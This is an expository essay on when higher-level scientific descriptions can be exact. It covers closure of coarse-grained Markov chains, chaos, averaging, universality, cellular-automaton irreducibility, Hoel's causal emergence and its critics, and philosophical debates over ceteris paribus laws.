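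Gases are highly symmetric because their molecules are alike. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model, in which *n* molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, their number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. Neither probability depends on which molecules are in which chamber. With 40 molecules, the system has about a trillion microstates, but the count in the left chamber has only 41 possible values and follows an exact law. If half the molecules moved less readily than the others, the count alone would no longer determine these probabilities.

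People are less interchangeable than molecules. Atay and colleagues model 100 people in two communities of 50, each of whom holds the opinion yes or no. At each step, one person meets another and either copies that person's opinion or, less often, takes the opposite one. People are more likely to meet someone from their own community. The total number of people who say yes doesn't follow an exact law. A total of 50 might mean that one community is unanimous for yes and the other for no, so that most meetings are between people who already agree, or that both communities are evenly split, so that disagreement is common. Counting each community separately does give an exact law, but it requires 2,601 macrostates instead of 101.

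Atay and colleagues conclude that the more varied and constrained a system's interactions are, the less anyone can simplify it without losing exactness. This could explain part of Comte's ranking. People differ and choose whom they deal with, so a summary that treats them as interchangeable will probably leave out something that affects what happens next.

Rosas also tested the idea by simulating a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and settles into one of them. The network had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. Some groupings followed these symmetries, for example by recording the letter but not its orientation. These groupings allowed much better predictions of their own state 250 steps later than random groupings with the same number of groups. The result fits the theory, but the stored patterns were chosen to have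 these symmetries, and most systems of interest have no such obvious symmetry.

### Three kinds of closure

A higher-level description is closed if its own variables are enough to predict its future. Rosas and colleagues distinguish three versions of this idea and take computer software as their model. When a program computes *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on *a* and *b* but not on what individual electrons do.

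A description is informationally closed if someone who knows the whole history of its macrostates could not predict future macrostates any better by also learning the microstates. The low/high grouping of the four-state cycle is not lumpable, but it is informationally closed because this definition allows predictions to use past macrostates. Atay and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring the current macrostate alone to be enough, which rules out the low/high grouping.

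To define causal closure, we can sort all possible histories of microstates into classes, putting two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for future macrostates. We then sort the histories of macrostates by the same test. The description is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. Every low-level difference that affects future macrostates then shows up in the macrostates, and adjusting the microstates in finer detail gives no further control over the macrostates.

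Computational closure compares the simplest machines that could produce two sequences of observations, one of microstates and one of macrostates. Each state of a machine is a class of histories that give the same probabilities for future observations, and each new observation moves the machine to its next state. A description is computationally closed if merging states of the microstate machine produces the macrostate machine. The machine for the four-state cycle has four states, and the machine for the odd/even readings has two. Merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 turns the first machine into the second, so the odd/even description is computationally closed.

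Rosas and colleagues prove that a description is informationally closed if and only if it is causally closed. They also prove that such a description is computationally closed if each macrostate depends only on the present microstate.

The reverse does not hold, and their counterexample again has four states. From state 1 or 3, the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, an observer who sees only low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4) sees a series of fair coin tosses, and past readings don't help predict the next one. The machine for coin tosses has a single state, and merging all the states of any machine produces a single-state machine, so the description is computationally closed. But someone who knew the state could predict the next reading with certainty, because states 1 and 3 always lead to a low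 reading and states 2 and 4 to a high one.

The table gives the average uncertainty about the next group in each example, in bits, for observers who know different things. For the weather in Oz, the figures are long-run averages.

| System and groups | Present group known | All past groups known too | Microstate known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle, odd/even | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed cycle, low/high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
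| Random chain, low/high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oz, sun/bad weather | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Oz, snow/no snow | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.925 |

A grouping is lumpable if knowing the microstate doesn't help you predict future groups any better than knowing the present group does. Odd/even and sun/bad weather are both lumpable. A grouping is informationally closed if knowing the microstate doesn't help you predict future groups any better than knowing all the groups so far does. This is true of those two groupings and also of low/high in the fixed cycle.

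Causal closure is a weaker property than its name suggests. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees something about interventions only if the lower-level description is complete. If that description leaves out a relevant cause, the classes of histories show only what is useful for prediction. In Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* (2024), complex-systems researcher Chris Adami was uncomfortable with the broader idea that the large scale can drive the small one, because researchers invented the large-scale variables. The equivalence proof gives his doubt some support, because it shows that causal closure depends only on predictive information. Closure also doesn't mean that a description is interesting. Rosas and colleagues note that pure random noise can be informationally closed.

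Living things seem to be only partly closed. In the Quanta article, heart muscle cells work much the same way despite many differences in their proteins and active genes, but one wrong letter in a DNA sequence can be catastrophic. Liu and Zhang measure such partial failures by a "closure defect", the largest gap between the two routes to a prediction. In our examples, we can take the gap to be the error in the probability of a group. Without memory, the defect is 0 for odd/even. For low/high in the fixed cycle it is at least 0.5, because the true probability is either 0 or 1 and any single estimate is at least 0.5 away from one of them. For snow/no snow it can be as small as 0.125, if the forecaster always gives snow a probability of 3/8 after a snowless day.

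### How small unknown differences grow

In some systems, a small error grows quickly. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Applied repeatedly to 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 again. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.608 and 0.216. The gap doubles at each step, from 0.001 at the start to 0.016 after four steps and 0.256 after eight. After nine steps, one number is 0.4 and the other is 0.912.

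The loss is easy to count in binary, where the digits after the point are all 0 or 1 and stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping only the fractional part deletes the digit that crossed the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Someone who knows the first ten digits of the starting number, or its value to about one part in a thousand, knows nine digits after one step and none after ten. Predicting ten steps further requires a measurement about a thousand times finer. Predicting whether the number will be above or below one half after 100 steps requires 101 binary digits, or about 30 decimal places.

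An observer who records only which quarter of the range the number is in would see this rule produce the random chain in Rosas and colleagues' counterexample. The rule moves a number in the first or third quarter to the first or second, and a number in the second or fourth quarter to the third or fourth. Which of the two possible quarters comes next depends on the number's third binary digit, which the observer has not recorded. For a starting number picked at random, that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Past readings don't help, because they add only digits that the rule has already deleted.

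Systems in which small differences grow like this are chaotic, and they can be very simple. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, describes the best-known case, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Lorenz reduced the flow of a fluid heated from below to three equations in three variables. One number in the equations, *r*, is the temperature difference across the fluid divided by the difference at which the fluid starts to circulate. With Lorenz's other settings, steady circulation becomes unstable once *r* exceeds about 24.7. He used 28, and the motion was chaotic. The equations have the same form above and below that threshold, but long-range prediction is possible only where the motion settles down.

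Chaos is therefore a separate source of error from coarse-graining. It can arise in systems that are not complex in Comte's sense, and it can limit prediction at any level, including the lowest.

### Exact laws and exact predictions

McKenzie distinguishes three meanings of prediction. Logical prediction means deducing the properties of a whole from its parts. Historical prediction means foreseeing a phenomenon before anyone observes it. Scientists failed to do this with superconductivity, although they knew the laws that its components obey. Dynamical prediction means working out a later state from an earlier one, and this is the kind that chaos limits.

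A law can be exact and still give poor predictions of how a system will change. The doubling rule has no exceptions and involves no chance, but anyone who measures the starting number with limited precision soon knows nothing about what the number has become. The sun/bad-weather law in Oz is exact in that it gives the correct probability every day, and more detail about today's weather wouldn't improve it. But after bad weather the chance of sun the next day is only 1 in 4, so the law can't predict which day the sun will return.

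Large errors in a science's predictions therefore do not show that its laws are wrong. They may come from imprecise measurements, from chance in the system or from variables that leave out something important. Measuring the same variables more precisely helps only with the first. Under the doubling rule, each extra binary digit lets the observer predict one more step. In the random chain, an observer who is certain that the present reading is low still has only a 50% chance of predicting the next one correctly, and improving on that takes a different variable, not a more careful measurement of low and high. Comte thought that sociology was less precise than astronomy because people had not fully mastered its phenomena. If the trouble lies in the variables, sociologists could collect far better data on them and still not close the gap.

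## When a higher-level description is the more exact one

In some systems, the higher-level description gives smaller errors than the lower-level one, the opposite of what Comte's ranking suggests. But someone who knew the exact microstate and the rules, and could do any calculation, would never predict macrostates worse than someone who knew only the present macrostate, because they could ignore the extra detail. A higher level can therefore be more exact only if people lack the detail, can't do the calculation, or are asking a question about macrostates that is easier than the one about microstates. In practice, at least one of these is nearly always true.

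### Averaging

If you toss a coin 100 times, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about 5, or 10 per cent. With 10,000 tosses, it will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50, or 1 per cent. The typical difference grows with the square root of the number of tosses, while the expected number of heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses. For a total over *N* independent parts, the relative error therefore shrinks as 1/√*N*.

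Molecules in the Ehrenfest model's two connected chambers behave like tossed coins, because in the long run each is equally likely to be in either chamber. With 40 molecules, the number in the left chamber typically differs from 20 by about 3, or 16 per cent. With 10²² molecules, roughly the number in 0.4 litres of air, the typical difference is 50 billion molecules, but that is only one part in 10¹¹, too small for any ordinary pressure gauge to detect.

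*Prediction* (2010) notes that each air molecule in an office takes a chaotic path, which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the air as a whole closely follows the gas law *pV* = *nRT*, where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* the temperature and *R* a constant. The collisions help because they keep the molecules nearly independent of one another, so their random variations average out. But averaging removes only random variation. The gas law ignores the space that molecules take up and the forces between them, so it becomes inaccurate at high pressure, however many molecules there are.

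Averaging reduces error much less when the parts are correlated. Suppose every pair of parts has a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means they vary independently and 1 means they vary exactly together. The error of the average then never falls below √*ρ* times the error of a single part. With a correlation of only 0.01, an average over a million people is about as exact as an average over 100 independent people. Traders in a market read the same news and watch the same prices, and a falling price can make more of them sell, so their mistakes often add up instead of cancelling.

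Averaging also does little to reduce variation when there are few parts or when a few of them dominate. Suppose one firm makes half of an industry's sales and 1,000 small firms share the rest equally. If each firm's sales vary independently by 10 per cent, the industry's total varies by 5 per cent. With 1,001 equal firms, it would vary by only 0.3 per cent.

Mill thought that a claim that is only probable about individuals can be certain about large groups. This holds for fatal accidents in an ordinary year, which are mostly unrelated, but not for withdrawals during a bank run, because each withdrawal can prompt others.

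### Universality

Universality means that different systems follow the same law, whereas averaging makes the totals of one system steady. For example, if you heat liquid carbon dioxide in a sealed container of the right size, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it denser, until they become identical at the critical point, where the temperature *T*c is 31 degrees Celsius. Just below *T*c, the difference in density at temperature *T* is proportional to (*T*c − *T*)^β, where β is about 0.33. Getting ten times closer to *T*c therefore roughly halves the difference. Xenon has the same exponent, although its atoms are very different from carbon dioxide molecules. The same exponent also describes how the strength of certain magnets falls as they approach the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

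Physicists explain this with renormalisation, a way of working out how a system's laws change at larger scales. In the Ising model, which McKenzie treats as the emblematic toy model of emergence, a magnet is a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. To renormalise it, we divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine do. We then work out how strongly the new arrows affect each other, shrink the picture so that the new grid looks like the old one, and repeat.

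Most details of the original forces become weaker at each step. For example, a detail that halves each time falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. A few features grow instead, including the distance from the critical temperature. If two materials differ only in details that fade, they end up with the same large-scale description.

Averaging alone could not produce this result. Near the critical point, correlations between atoms extend over very long distances, and fluctuations become so large that a clear fluid turns milky, yet the exponent is still the same from one material to the next.

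But universality covers only a few quantities, and only near the critical point. The critical temperature itself is 31°C for carbon dioxide and 374°C for water, and calculating it requires the details that renormalisation discards. The exponents also depend on a few broad properties, such as whether a magnet's atoms can point only up or down or in any direction.

### Software

Engineers can also make a higher level exact on purpose. Rosas and colleagues use software as their model of a closed description and stress that designers can write a program once and run it on many kinds of hardware. This works because the hardware suppresses its own variation. In one long-standing standard for 5-volt chips, each component must read anything below 0.8 volts as 0 and anything above 2 volts as 1, but must send out less than 0.4 volts for a 0 and more than 2.4 volts for a 1. A signal can therefore pick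 up to 0.4 volts of noise, and the next component will still read it correctly and send out a clean one. Small errors disappear at each step instead of building up over millions of steps.

Engineers can remove larger errors by storing extra copies. Suppose a memory cell is wrong once in 1,000 readings. If a computer stores each digit in three independent cells and uses the majority value, the result will be wrong about three times in a million. As with averaging, this works only when the errors are independent, so the extra copies don't help if a power cut wipes all three cells at once.

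Software is closed only for the questions its designers had in mind. The sum of two numbers doesn't depend on the make of the chip, but the time needed to compute it does, and an overheated chip may get the sum wrong.

Rosas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced similar levels in living things. An organism survives by acting on its surroundings and on itself, and some actions are much easier than others. Warming a glass of water is easy, for example, but changing the momentum of one particular molecule in it is almost impossible. Organisms would benefit, then, from having large-scale variables that reliably control other large-scale variables. This argument gives a reason to expect such levels, but it doesn't show how closed any particular level in an organism is.

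People also design social systems that can be described exactly at a higher level. Economists can't predict what someone will buy tomorrow, but if that person has £100 in the bank and spends £20, the balance will be £80, because bankers designed accounts so that only the amount of a purchase affects the balance.

### Systems without a shortcut

Even someone who knows a system's microstate and rules exactly may be unable to predict it quickly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram explored this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at each step under a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under some rules the row settles down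 or repeats, but under others it looks random or produces structures that move and collide.

Wolfram suggested that many of the complicated rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to running them. Finding the row after a million steps takes a million steps, or another calculation just as long. He thought such systems are common in nature and that this explains why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

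In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a coarser version of such a system might still have a shortcut. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single new colour, and looked for a rule that the blocks follow exactly, whatever the starting row. They found one for 240 of the 256 original rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their variants that swap left with right, black with white, or both.

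Rule 146 shows how this can work. Its cells look random, but if we group them into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This happens because rule 146 can produce a run of three or more black cells only from a run two cells longer, so solid black regions shrink by one cell at each end per step. After three steps they have lost one block at each end, which matches one step of rule 128. Changing a cell inside a block that is not solid black may alter the pattern of individual cells without limit in space and time, but it never affects the colour of any block unless it makes that block solid black.

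Rule 128 is exact here, but we learn little from it. If the row starts at random, a block has a 1 in 8 chance of being black at the start, 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. The prediction is soon just that no block is solid black, while the individual cells continue to form complicated patterns.

Two years later, Israeli and Goldenfeld gave a more useful example in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If we count the cars in each pair of cells, the pairs follow an exact rule with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

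The 240 automata have exact coarser versions, but those versions are not always predictable. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, since it can imitate any computer. When they grouped its cells into blocks of six, they could merge only two of the 64 block patterns. They also found a completely predictable version, but it records only whether a block of five cells is white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the answer is always no after the first step. They acknowledged that this is trivial and looked for a better case among more complicated automata. They found one with 14 colours that can also imitate any computer. When its cells are grouped in pairs, the pairs follow a rule under which nothing ever changes. However, its designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the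 gaps with instructions to stay the same.

Some later accounts make the result sound stronger than this. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system, but doesn't mention how little the simple version records. *Mastering Uncertainty* concludes that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. That conclusion is too strong, because the variables that allow a shortcut for rule 110 may leave out everything anyone wants to know.

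Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that limited computing power caused the 16 failures, and conjectured that almost every automaton has an exact coarser version if the blocks are large enough. Their numerical tests support this, but many of the successes are trivial in the same way as the one for rule 110. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow later searched for blocks of up to seven cells that turn one of the 256 rules into another. They found 56 new cases with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven, which would have taken the original method about 10²⁷ years to search.

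### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that a higher-level description can capture causes better than a complete lower-level one. He calls this causal emergence. Hoel (2016) compares the two descriptions to a map and its territory and argues that the map can be more informative. One of his examples is a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The temperature of the room was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of molecules was not, because countless other arrangements would have produced it too.

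Hoel measures this with two quantities. Determinism is high if each state leads reliably to one next state. Degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same next state, so that the effect reveals little about its cause. For a system with *n* states, where we imagine setting each state equally often,

determinism = 1 − *H*(next | present) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − *H*(next) / log₂ *n*

score = determinism − degeneracy.

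*H*(next) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next state, and *H*(next | present) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the present state.

Suppose states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 3 and 4 likewise each lead to 3 or 4. Knowing the present state leaves one bit of uncertainty out of a possible two, so determinism is 0.5. All four states are equally common as effects, so degeneracy is 0 and the score is 0.5. If we merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, each pair always leads to itself, and the score rises to 1. Hoel compares this to error correction, because merging the states leaves out the random part of the process, much as small changes in voltage don't affect the bits in a computer.

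In a six-state example from Jansma and Hoel's *Engineering Emergence* (2025), the full description scores 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while a badly chosen grouping with the same number of groups lowers it to 0.13.

However, the pairs don't improve prediction. Subtracting the second formula from the first shows that the score is the information the present state gives about the next one, divided by log₂ *n*, the most that *n* states could give. Six states could give 2.58 bits, so a score of 0.63 means they give 1.63 bits. Three pairs could give 1.58 bits, so a score of 0.84 means they give 1.33 bits. The pairs therefore give less information, but they come closer to the maximum for a description of their size.

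### The weighting of interventions

The original theory, which Hoel published with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, compared levels by their effective information, measured in bits and not divided by log₂ *n*. On that measure, the higher level sometimes scored more than the lower one. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. Setting all four states equally often gives 0.81 bits. Merging the first three and setting the two resulting groups equally often gives 1 bit.

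The gain comes entirely from the change in weights. In the first calculation we set states 1 to 3 three-quarters of the time, but in the second we set their group only half the time. If we keep the weights at three-quarters and one-quarter, the groups also give 0.81 bits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly objected that the larger scale has no more information if it keeps the smaller scale's weights. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, describes the equal weighting as extraneous to the system.

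In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel attributed Aaronson's criticism to a misunderstanding. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) then reported gains at higher levels on many other measures of causation and under several weightings. The one exception was average effective information with naturally occurring weights, the case Aaronson had raised. The paper responds that, with those weights, this quantity is just mutual information, a measure of statistical association that researchers don't traditionally use to measure causation.

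Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory and defended equal weights more directly. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, we compare the switch up with the switch down, without counting the atoms in each position. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) similarly argues that the ultimate test of a level is whether it lets us control the system, not just passively predict it. This is a good reason to give the two groups equal weight if we want to know what setting a group does. But setting each of four states equally often is a different experiment from setting each of two groups equally often, so a higher figure for the groups does not show that the higher level does better on the same question.

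Hoel also points out that the revised score can rise even if the weights carry over from the lower level. In the example with three states merged, it rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But the information is 0.81 bits in both cases, and the score doubles only because the maximum falls from two bits to one. The revision makes the theory depend less on the weights, but the result now depends on dividing by the size of the description.

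### Failures of closure

The critique from the California Institute of Technology also argued that Hoel's higher-level interventions are ambiguous. Setting the system to a group does not specify which of the group's states it is in, and the effect may depend on that. Suppose we change the example with two pairs so that state 1 never leads out of its pair, but state 2 does 20 per cent of the time, going to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The averaged description gives the first pair a 10 per cent chance of leading to the second, which is wrong for both states. Even so, the score is higher for the pairs (0.76) than for the four states (0.41).

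In *Now published*, a post about the revised theory, Hoel concedes that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". *Causal Emergence 2.0* deals with the problem of closure by discarding any grouping whose behaviour is inconsistent with that of the underlying states. But Jansma and Hoel dropped this requirement later the same year. They say that checking for consistency did not change their results significantly, though they do not show the data.

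Liu and Zhang, writing in November 2026, take the criticism more seriously. They note that the original theory chose the grouping with the most effective information and gave no weight to errors in closure. Later versions also require the groups to predict the underlying states to a set accuracy. In Liu and Zhang's own framework, any claim of emergence is relative to a chosen grouping and measure. A grouping should meet the closure condition, at least approximately, before its score is compared with others. Closure alone is not enough either, as Hoel also argues, so the two requirements work best together.

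Even with both, there is no gain if the lower level is fully deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. The four-state cycle, for example, already scores 1, and so does its odd/even grouping. Hoel accepts that causal emergence would vanish in such a system, but he thinks few scientific models are like that. A model of a cell or an economy covers only part of the world, and whatever it leaves out appears in the model as noise.

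## Why laws outside physics have exceptions

Economists, biologists and psychologists rarely find a law without exceptions, because their models leave out so much of the world. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about where the exceptions come from and whether a generalisation with exceptions should count as a law.

A good example is the species–area law in ecology, *S* = *cA*ᶻ, where *S* is the number of species of some group on an island of area *A*, and *c* and *z* are positive constants. If *z* is 0.25, an island ten times as large has 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as many species, and an island needs sixteen times the area to have twice as many. The usual explanation is that larger islands are easier for stray animals to reach and support larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance. The constants vary by group and region, so they are different for land birds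 in Indonesia and beetles in the Antilles. Even with the right constants, some islands don't fit the law. Lange (2002) points out in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that a small island may have more species than a larger one if it is closer to the mainland or has more varied habitats.

### One kind of money, many physical forms

Some everyday laws translate easily into a lower-level science. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999) gives the example of a law cooks know, that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' law from chemistry.

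The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that most sciences other than physics do not translate like this. His example is Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good, because people spend their worst coins and keep the best. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of shell beads, with banknotes and by signing cheques. A physical description of all payments would be a long list joined by "or", including every currency people could ever invent. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if that list matched any kind that physicists recognise.

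Fodor used multiple realisation, as in Putnam's example of the peg, to explain exceptions. Suppose a higher-level law says that *A* leads to *B*, and that *A* has three physical forms. By the laws of physics, two of them always lead to some form of *B*, but the third leads to something else. Whenever *A* takes the third form, the higher-level law fails, although no physical law does. For example, someone may decide to stand up and fail because of a cramp. This is an exception to a psychological law about decisions, but a physiologist can explain it without any exception to the laws of physiology. Fodor added that any exceptions to the laws of physics would have to be random, because there is no lower level at which to explain them.

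Economists could avoid such exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind with its own laws. But they would then have no laws about money in general. Fodor concluded that scientists outside physics accept some exceptions to keep their generalisations.

The argument shows that a higher-level law can have exceptions even if everything beneath it follows strict rules. It does not show that multiple realisation always produces exceptions, or how common they are. An enormous number of molecular arrangements can give a gas the same pressure, yet its pressure can be predicted extremely well. Whether exceptions arise depends on whether the different physical forms behave alike in the relevant respect, the same condition that makes a Markov chain lumpable. The American philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticised the use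 of multiple realisation to argue that other sciences cannot be reduced to physics. Fodor's account of exceptions does not depend on this irreducibility, because it requires only that some physical forms behave differently from the rest.

### Interference and unlucky arrangements

Luke Glynn's *Is There High-Level Causation?* distinguishes between exceptions that come from outside a system and those that come from its own microstate. In another of Fodor's examples, old rivers meander except where somebody has built a levee. The levee is interference from outside, and geologists cannot rule it out in geological terms because neither "levee" nor "somebody" is a term in geology.

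The law that ice melts in hot water could have an exception even if nothing interferes. Almost every arrangement of the molecules leads to melting, but in a tiny proportion of them the ice would grow and the water would get hotter. Physicists deal with this by making the law probabilistic, so that melting is overwhelmingly likely and the law allows for the very rare case in which the ice grows.

Glynn thinks this approach might make many higher-level laws exact in the same sense as the sun/bad-weather law in Oz, which always gives the right probability. Physicists can calculate the probability of melting because they have a standard way to weight the possible arrangements of molecules. But economists have no comparable way to weight the microstates of an economy, so they must estimate probabilities from past cases, and those probabilities may change.

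Interference is a problem for local predictions in physics too. Influences can travel at up to the speed of light, so to guarantee what will happen in a room one second from now, a physicist would need to know the state of everything within about 300,000 kilometres. Any generalisation that mentions only the contents of the room could have exceptions. In Glynn's account, physicists have an advantage because they can describe every possible interference in physical terms. Their laws may therefore be strict, but physicists would still need an impossible amount of information to guarantee a prediction.

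### Davidson on belief and rationality

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that psychology cannot have strict laws about beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. His reason, which does not apply to geology, was that we can identify these states only by treating a person as largely rational.

When we try to define a belief by what someone does, each correction to the definition brings in another mental term. For example, if a man answers "yes" when we ask whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, took the sound as a question and meant to answer it. We also can't assign beliefs one at a time, because what a person believes depends on what else they believe and want. If we interpreted someone as almost completely confused, we would have no reason to say they believed any particular thing. So we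 look for an interpretation that makes most of their beliefs consistent and true, and we revise it as we learn more.

Physical concepts have their own standards. For instance, measuring length makes sense only if, whenever one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third, and that standard doesn't involve rationality. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect brain states with beliefs, because we must always be ready to reinterpret what a person believes to make better overall sense of them, whatever a law about their brain implies. Strict laws that mention only mental states are impossible too, because physical events constantly affect the mind. For example, a blow to the head can end a train of thought.

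Davidson still held that each mental event that causes or results from a physical event is physical. A particular decision may fall under a strict law of physics, but only when we describe it in physical terms.

Davidson admitted that his argument was not a proof, and it depends heavily on his view of what beliefs are. Someone who thinks a belief is simply a certain brain state, whether or not it fits a rational pattern, can reject the argument. Davidson would reply that this person is no longer talking about beliefs. Even if he is right, the argument rules out only perfect laws. He accepted that rough generalisations about people often give good reason to expect the next case to be similar, and his argument allows such a generalisation to be right 99 per cent of the time. It therefore can't explain how large the errors in psychology are, or why they should be larger than those in geology,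 which has no strict laws either.

### The risk of being false or empty

Scientists often qualify a generalisation with "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus* in Latin. A generalisation that holds only with this kind of qualification is a ceteris paribus law. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) gives the example that if demand for a product rises while supply stays the same, its price will rise. This can fail if there is a natural disaster, buyers act irrationally or sellers don't know that demand has risen.

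Lange had set out the resulting dilemma in 1993. Without a hedge, the law is false. If economists add "unless something interferes", they may be saying only that the price will rise unless it doesn't. No list of everything that might interfere would ever be complete. Ecologists have the same problem. Many islands contradict the bare species–area law, but if ecologists take any misfit as proof that something interfered, no island could count against the hedged version.

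The dilemma is less serious for some hedges than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes comparative laws, which require other factors to stay the same, from exclusive laws, which require disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" is mainly comparative. Researchers can test such a claim by randomly choosing who gets a drink before using a driving simulator. The two groups will then differ in other ways only by chance, so researchers don't need to list the other factors. The result is most reliable for people like those in the experiment. "Birds can fly, unless something interferes" is exclusive, and random assignment doesn't tell us what counts as interference.

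Lange argues that even an open-ended hedge can have a definite meaning. Suppose a runner says he can run a mile in four minutes, except on a muddy track, when injured, "or something like that". If he fails on a dry track in good health, he can't excuse himself by saying it was the third Sunday in March. Chemists use a similar hedge with the law that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms, and the mass of chromium per gram of oxygen can differ fivefold between samples. Chemists can recognise other minerals with this structure without first measuring whether their proportions vary. Similarly, ecologists can measure an island's distance from the mainland before they count its species, so they can't use distance as an excuse for every island that doesn't fit their law.

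Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, accept that hedged statements can be meaningful but argue that nobody can test them. We can't use "all *F*s are *G*s, other things being equal" to predict that the next *F* will be a *G*, or even how likely that is, unless we know that nothing will interfere. If we can check for interference, we can write that condition into the law and drop the hedge. They also deny that explaining away the exceptions is enough to support a law. Many white substances are safe to eat, and chemists can explain why each exception is unsafe, but this doesn't make it a law that white substances are safe, other things being equal.

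They suggest that scientists can keep hedged statements without believing in hedged laws. "Other things being equal, smoking causes cancer" would then be shorthand for testable results, such as how much more common lung cancer is among smokers and how compounds in tobacco smoke affect cells. Hüttemann (*Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, 2014) replies that physicists can test a hedged law without listing every disturbing factor, because they have methods for dealing with such factors.

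Hüttemann's reply is plausible for laboratory physics, but it helps less in fields where researchers can't isolate what they study. The suggestion from Earman and colleagues is useful for studying exactness whether or not hedged laws exist. An ecologist who reports the species–area law's typical error for reptiles in the West Indies tells us more than one who says the law holds other things being equal.

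### Whether physics needs hedges too

Earman and Roberts think the laws of fundamental physics need no clause allowing for exceptions. Einstein's law of gravitation relates the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it, Maxwell's laws relate electric and magnetic fields to each other, and neither includes such a clause. They argue that many supposed counterexamples confuse a law with its application to a particular case. A heated metal bar normally expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if someone is hammering on its ends or has encased it in something rigid. The list of such exceptions looks endless in everyday language, but Earman and colleagues point out that one condition in the language of physics covers it, that there is no external stress on the surface of the bar. They don't count the expansion rule as a law, because physicists derive it from laws together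 with assumptions about the bar.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that many laws of physics, too, are false as general statements and true only in special conditions. Snell's law, which describes how much light bends when it passes between transparent materials, holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction, and she says most materials are not like that. The law of gravitation seems to give the wrong motion for a charged body, because an electric force also acts on it. In her later work, she argues that laws describe what things have the capacity to do, and that things do this reliably only where nothing interferes, as in a carefully shielded experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller likewise holds that physical laws are exactly true only in idealised models.

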